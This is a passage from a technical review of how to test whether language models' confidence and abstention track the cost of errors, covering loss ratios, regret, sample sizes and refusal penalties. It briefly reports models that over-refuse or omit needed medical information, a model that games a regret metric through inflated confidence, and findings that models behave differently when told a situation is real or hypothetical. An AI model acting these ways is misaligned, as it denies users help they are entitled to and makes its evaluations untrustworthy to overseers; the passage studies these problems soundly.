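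A more direct method is to penalise tail miscalibration itself. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained models of British wind speeds on

average score + γ × tail miscalibration,

where the second term measures how far the forecasts fail the checks on how often extremes occur and how severe they are. A larger γ gives the tail more importance. They tried simple formulas, neural networks and generative models, which produce samples from a distribution. Under ordinary training, none of the three was calibrated for extreme winds, so greater flexibility alone did not solve the problem. The penalty made forecasts of extremes more reliable, but worsened overall calibration and accuracy.

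Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. An emergency service may accept worse forecasts of light winds, but a wind farm may not, because it earns most of its income on ordinary days. Developers who use the digit method to train language models could face the same choice, because checking only high thresholds means training on a threshold-weighted CRPS.

### From better scores to more careful decisions

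The training by He and colleagues is the only one of these methods that has made a language model act more cautiously as the required certainty rises. The confidence rewards improved models' stated confidence, and the rewards for quantities improved their distributions. The experiments with these rewards did not vary how much harm an error would do, so any benefit when the stakes are high depends on a user or program acting on the improved estimates.

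Even the study by He and colleagues tested an easier skill than the one models lacked in RiskEval. Their prompt gave the model a confidence threshold, for example telling it to answer only if it was at least 90% confident. RiskEval gave models a penalty and left them to work out the threshold. Most real tasks give only a description of what could go wrong. A model that follows a stated threshold may still fail to see that a payment to a new account calls for a higher threshold than a web search.

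The thresholds were also modest. He and colleagues trained on targets up to 90% and tested up to 95%, where the penalty for an error is 19 times the reward for a right answer. On competition mathematics, the 30-billion-parameter model's behaviour kept changing smoothly up to 95%. But the lawyer should skip a $10 check on a ruling only when confidence is above 99.98%, because an error would cost about 5,000 times as much as the check. To show that a model is that reliable, a developer would need about 15,000 such answers in a row without an error.

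## How can one test whether confidence tracks expected consequences?

An ordinary calibration test needs questions, answers and stated confidences. To test whether confidence tracks expected consequences, the evaluator also has to specify how bad each error would be, and vary that without changing how hard the question is. Existing studies each provide part of such a test.

### Putting a cost on each error

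The evaluator needs a unit of loss, such as dollars or days in hospital, because expected loss is a probability multiplied by an amount. People who know the subject should then estimate the loss from a wrong answer to each question, without seeing any model's answers. If they saw the answers, a fluent error might seem less harmful than a clumsy one, and their estimate for the same question would differ between models.

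*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rated the harm of wrong answers to 15,000 questions separately from grading the answers. Language models compared the questions four at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. A statistical model turned these choices into a harm score for each question, ranging from 0.07 to 105 with a median of 2, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. For 1,500 of the questions, 25 graduate students made the same kind of comparison, and their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the models'.

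Comparisons are easier to make than dollar estimates, but they mainly produce a ranking. If every judge rates a wrong dose as worse than a wrong date, their choices will be the same whether the dose is ten times as harmful or 10,000 times. An evaluator can fix this by having experts put dollar figures on a few dozen questions spread along the ranking. Another problem is that most of the judging models were also among the 20 models tested. A model that fails to identify a question as dangerous may rate a wrong answer as fairly harmless and also answer carelessly, and the benchmark would then record little harm.

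Model-written labels are least reliable where they require expertise. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three AI judges' agreement on severity was 0.71 for statements about dosage but only 0.31 for overconfident claims, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found AI judges unreliable at spotting unsafe financial advice, though better with overt harms such as violence. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common disagreement between GPT-4o and clinicians was over responses that GPT-4o rated as potentially very harmful and a clinician rated as best practice.

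Experts disagree too, and the evaluator has to decide in advance how to combine their ratings. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted bad medical advice into five classes, from no harm to death, and the researchers kept the more severe label when two clinicians differed. That rule is sensible for a safety screen, but it would make actual losses look too high in a comparison with predicted losses, where averaging the ratings is better.

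### Crossing difficulty with stakes

Questions about drug doses may be harder than questions about dates and more dangerous to get wrong. If a model is less confident about doses, the evaluator can't tell whether the difficulty or the danger is responsible. The evaluator can separate the two by asking the same question several times and changing only what depends on the answer. For example, the evaluator could ask a model which court issued a ruling, once for a student's reading list and once for a legal brief.

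The evaluator should do this with both easy and hard questions. Suppose a check costs $10 and always finds the right answer. The table gives the expected loss from relying on an unchecked answer and shows whether checking is the better choice.

| | An error costs $20 | An error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, 99.5% sure | $0.10, rely on it | $5, rely on it |
| Hard question, 60% sure | $8, rely on it | $400, check it |

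A system that checked every hard question would make the right choice in three of the four cases, and so would one that checked every question where a mistake would be serious. Only a system that combines the probability of a mistake with its severity gets all four right.

A model can fail this test because it misjudges its chances of being right, misjudges the consequences, or doesn't combine the two. Giving it some of the numbers helps separate these causes. In one experiment from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, 12 versions of small open models received their own answer, the probability that it was right, and the minimum probability required for giving it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the requirement) to 1 (following it exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the requirement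 from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points. A model that passes when given all the numbers may therefore still fail when it has to estimate one.

Models may also fail to judge from a description how bad a wrong answer would be. Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. Overall scores improved greatly for two models and barely changed for the other two. For three of the four, a simple hint about refusing worked better.

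Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the decision threshold unchanged, whereas raising only the penalty for an error raises it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with even odds. When the gamble was worth $10 on average, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 5% less than that to avoid the risk, and at $10 million they would accept about 15% less. This is risk aversion, which may suit a user who can't afford to lose. A test that only scales up the payoffs can't show whether a model adjusts to how large the loss from an error is relative to the gain.

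### What to record

For each case, the evaluator collects the probability that the answer is right, a distribution for the size of the loss if it is wrong, and what the model does. The distribution can consist of the chances that the loss would exceed $100, $1,000, $10,000 and so on. If the model declines to answer, the evaluator then asks for its best guess, as in *I-CALM*, because otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether declining prevented an error.

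A sound system should show four things:

- Its stated probability stays the same when only the cost of an error changes.
- The confidence it requires before acting rises with that cost.
- Within each band of stakes, a share p of the statements made with confidence p are true.
- Within each band, the predicted loss is close to the realised loss.

The last of these calls for a ratio. For case i, let pᵢ be the stated probability of being right and mᵢ the average of the stated loss distribution. Let eᵢ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and xᵢ the actual cost of the error. For each band of stakes,

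loss ratio = Σ (1 − pᵢ)mᵢ / Σ eᵢxᵢ.

A value below 1 means the system underestimates its losses. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, the ratio is 1.8 for the low-stakes answers and 0.2 for the high-stakes ones.

A ratio of 1 can still hide two mistakes. Suppose a system predicts ten errors costing $10,000 each, and it makes 20 errors costing $5,000 each. The total is right, although the system halved the number of errors and doubled their size. The evaluator should therefore also report the two parts of the ratio:

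(predicted errors / actual errors) × (predicted loss per error / actual loss per error).

The first part tests probabilities and the second tests sizes. If a band contains no errors, the ratio's denominator is zero, so the evaluator can instead report the difference between predicted and realised loss, which is how Marx and Kuleshov express decision calibration for each action.

Sorting cases into bands by their stakes may also miss the group where the system goes wrong. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) prove in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that if a second model can predict a system's losses better than the system can, the system must be miscalibrated within some identifiable group of cases. An evaluator can train such a model and look at where its loss predictions differ most from the system's own.

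Regret measures whether the system acts on what it says. With λ as RiskEval's penalty for a wrong answer, Wang and colleagues define it as

regret = (1 + λ) × |c − λ/(1 + λ)| if the action conflicts with the stated confidence c, and 0 otherwise.

If a model reports 80% confidence and answers when the penalty λ is 100, its regret is 19.2 points, the expected loss at that confidence. But a model that always reports 100% confidence can answer every question with no regret. On RiskEval's hardest questions, a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret under high penalties, but its average confidence was 94% and its calibration error was 0.82. Low regret is therefore a good sign only if the loss ratio is also near 1.

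The third measure is how fast the system becomes more careful. Let A(λ) be the share of cases in which it abstains or checks at penalty λ, and A*(λ) the share in which its stated confidence says it should. For a low and a high penalty,

response = [A(high) − A(low)] / [A*(high) − A*(low)].

If abstention should rise from 20% to 60% but rises only to 30%, the response is 0.25, a quarter of the expected change. Averages can hide inconsistent choices, so the evaluator should also count questions that the model declines at a low penalty but answers at a higher one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports such reversals on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model.

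Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B how confident it had to be before answering, then fitted a curve to estimate how it weighed that requirement against its own confidence. A one-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the requirement, which made the model somewhat too cautious.

### Why ECE misses the costly errors

Expected calibration error (ECE) can't replace these measures, even for a user who cares only about the number of errors. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) points out that ECE counts a gap of 0.05 equally at 55% and at 95% confidence. A model that is 55% confident but right 50% of the time makes 50 errors in 100 answers instead of the expected 45, or 11% more. A model that is 95% confident but right 90% of the time makes ten instead of five, or twice as many. People with a lot to lose act only on high confidence, where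 the same gap increases errors by the largest proportion.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the calibrated size ratio instead:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1/(1 − pᵢ), summed over the wrong answers,

where N is the number of all answers. An error at 95% confidence counts as 20, because a calibrated model makes one such error in 20 answers, and an error at 99.9% counts as 1,000. The ratio averages 1 for a calibrated model. It is 1.11 for the model that says 55% and 2 for the one that says 95%.

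They also prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily high while ECE stays below 1/N. For example, a model that gives 1,000 answers at 99.9999% confidence and gets one wrong has an ECE just under 0.001, which looks excellent, but a CSR of 1,000. A calibrated model would make one such error in a million answers.

The CSR uses high confidence as a stand-in for high stakes and doesn't account for the severity of each error. Overconfidence in some answers can also cancel underconfidence in others. The CSR is noisiest at the highest confidence levels, where it matters most. For 1,000 answers from a calibrated model, its standard deviation is 0.31 if every answer has 99% confidence and 1.0 if every answer has 99.9%. It is a useful warning sign when no one has rated the severity of errors, but the loss ratio is better when those ratings exist.

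### How many cases are enough?

Testing whether stakes change a model's stated confidence takes relatively few questions if each question is asked at two levels of stakes. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift. If the change in confidence between the two versions of a question has a standard deviation of ten points, about 31 questions are enough. If the evaluator used different questions at each level, and confidence had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the test would need about 390 questions per level.

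Testing the loss ratio requires far more cases. An event with a 1% chance happens about ten times in 1,000 cases, and ten occurrences are compatible with any true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. An event with a 0.1% chance needs 10,000 cases for the same relative precision.

If the losses also differ in size, the uncertainty grows. Let k be the expected number of errors and v the standard deviation of the loss per error divided by its mean. The total loss then has a relative standard error of

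√((1 + v²)/k).

With ten errors of equal size, this is 32%. With ten errors and a v of 3, it is 100%. Bringing it down to 10% takes 100 errors if they are equal in size and 1,000 if v is 3. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, collecting that many errors takes 10,000 or 100,000 cases, respectively.

Even this formula can fail when tails are fat, because v may be infinite. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculates that averaging 30 observations of a Gaussian variable is as reliable as averaging 543 observations of a Pareto variable with a tail index of 3, which is still a fairly mild tail. When the index is lower, a single case can determine the ratio.

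Suppose ten errors each cause a loss of at least 100, following a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5. The average loss is 300, so a perfect forecaster predicts a total of 3,000. In half of all such tests, no loss exceeds about 606 and the total averages only 1,910, so the forecaster seems to have overestimated the losses. In the other half, the total averages 4,090. About 6% of the time, a single loss is larger than the 3,000 predicted for all ten.

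An evaluator in this position shouldn't report the ratio alone, but could give an upper bound on the expected loss. If 1,000 independent cases contain no severe error, the severe error rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If a severe error costs at most $50,000, the expected loss from such errors is below about $150 per case. Readers can then judge whether a severe error could cost more than $50,000.

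The evaluator can also cap the losses. In the Pareto example, counting any loss above 1,000 as 1,000 lowers the average from 300 to 237, but it also lowers v to about 0.85, so the formula works again. The report should give the capped ratio, the number of losses above the cap, and the assumption used for the excess above the cap.

To learn about rare situations, an evaluator can add stress cases, which are hard questions with severe consequences, and report the results for those cases alone. For example, a system's confidence might have implied one error in 80 severe cases when it made four. The evaluator still needs records of real use to estimate how often severe cases arise in practice, since the test deliberately includes many of them.

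Extreme value theory can sometimes extend the results beyond the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) splits 7,725 queries into a group for evaluation and a larger group standing in for deployment. Estimates from the first group predicted well the probability that the second would contain a query with a high chance of a harmful response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts, which rely on later queries resembling earlier ones. Both papers forecast how readily a model produces harmful output, so someone still has to estimate how much damage that output would cause.

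### How the test can mislead

A model can avoid every wrong answer by refusing every question. To detect this, *I-CALM* uses the best guesses that models give after declining:

error capture = share of wrong answers that the model withheld,

correct retention = share of right answers that it gave,

balance = error capture + correct retention − 1.

Refusing every question or refusing at random gives a balance of 0. When GPT-5 mini was allowed to say "I don't know", it answered 29% of the questions, and 22% of those answers were wrong. When the researchers instead kept the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence, 32% were wrong. The first method had a lower error rate but also a lower balance, 0.35 against 0.48, because it withheld more than half of the right answers. The evaluator can account for the stakes by weighting each withheld error by how serious its consequences would have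 been.

Refusals can also do harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on medical consultations, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omission harm on a scale of 0 to 4. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 4 while the other five models scored 1 or 2.

Lei and colleagues therefore charge a price r for each needless refusal. If an error costs L, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least

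(L − r)/(1 + L).

If the penalty for an error is 20, the confidence threshold for answering is 95% when refusing has no penalty and 86% when refusing has a penalty of 2. In one evaluation, the ranking of models was fairly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upwards. Evaluators should report results for several penalties, since the right one depends on what users do after a refusal.

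The wording of a prompt can matter far more than the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise, but it also barely rose in four other models that started between 38% and 66%. An evaluator who added the instruction only to the high-stakes prompts would have concluded that the models were very sensitive to stakes. Evaluators should therefore test each wording at every level of stakes and compare results only within the same wording. The same applies to phrases such as "be very careful", which instruct the model how to act as well as indicating how serious an error would be.

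Penalties that exist only in the prompt also may not show how a model handles real stakes, because losing 100 imaginary points has no consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether models treat such stakes as real, and warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what agents do. When they told models that game tokens would bring money or computing power, 20 of 42 comparisons showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise reports that calling a situation hypothetical or real changes how some models behave. A better test of an agent lets its mistakes have effects inside a sandbox, so that a deleted file stays deleted and later steps that need it fail.

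It also matters whether the model states its confidence before or after answering. *CALIBER* treats the first as confidence about the question and the second as confidence about a particular answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that confidence is modestly better calibrated when stated after answering, especially in mathematics. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that this later confidence reflects how firmly the model will stick to its answer more than whether the answer is right. If a model first decides to answer and then states a confidence that fits the decision, its regret will be low even if the decision was bad.

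The evaluator can reduce this risk by asking for the probability in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the stakes or the decision. But the model may give a different answer there, and its confidence would then apply to that answer instead of the original. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models wasted more of their abstentions on right answers than a rule based on separately measured confidence would have. The difference was 6.8 percentage points, but it was 1.3 or 14.8 under two other ways of handling changed answers. The evaluator can avoid the mismatch by showing the model its original answer and asking only how likely that answer is to be right.
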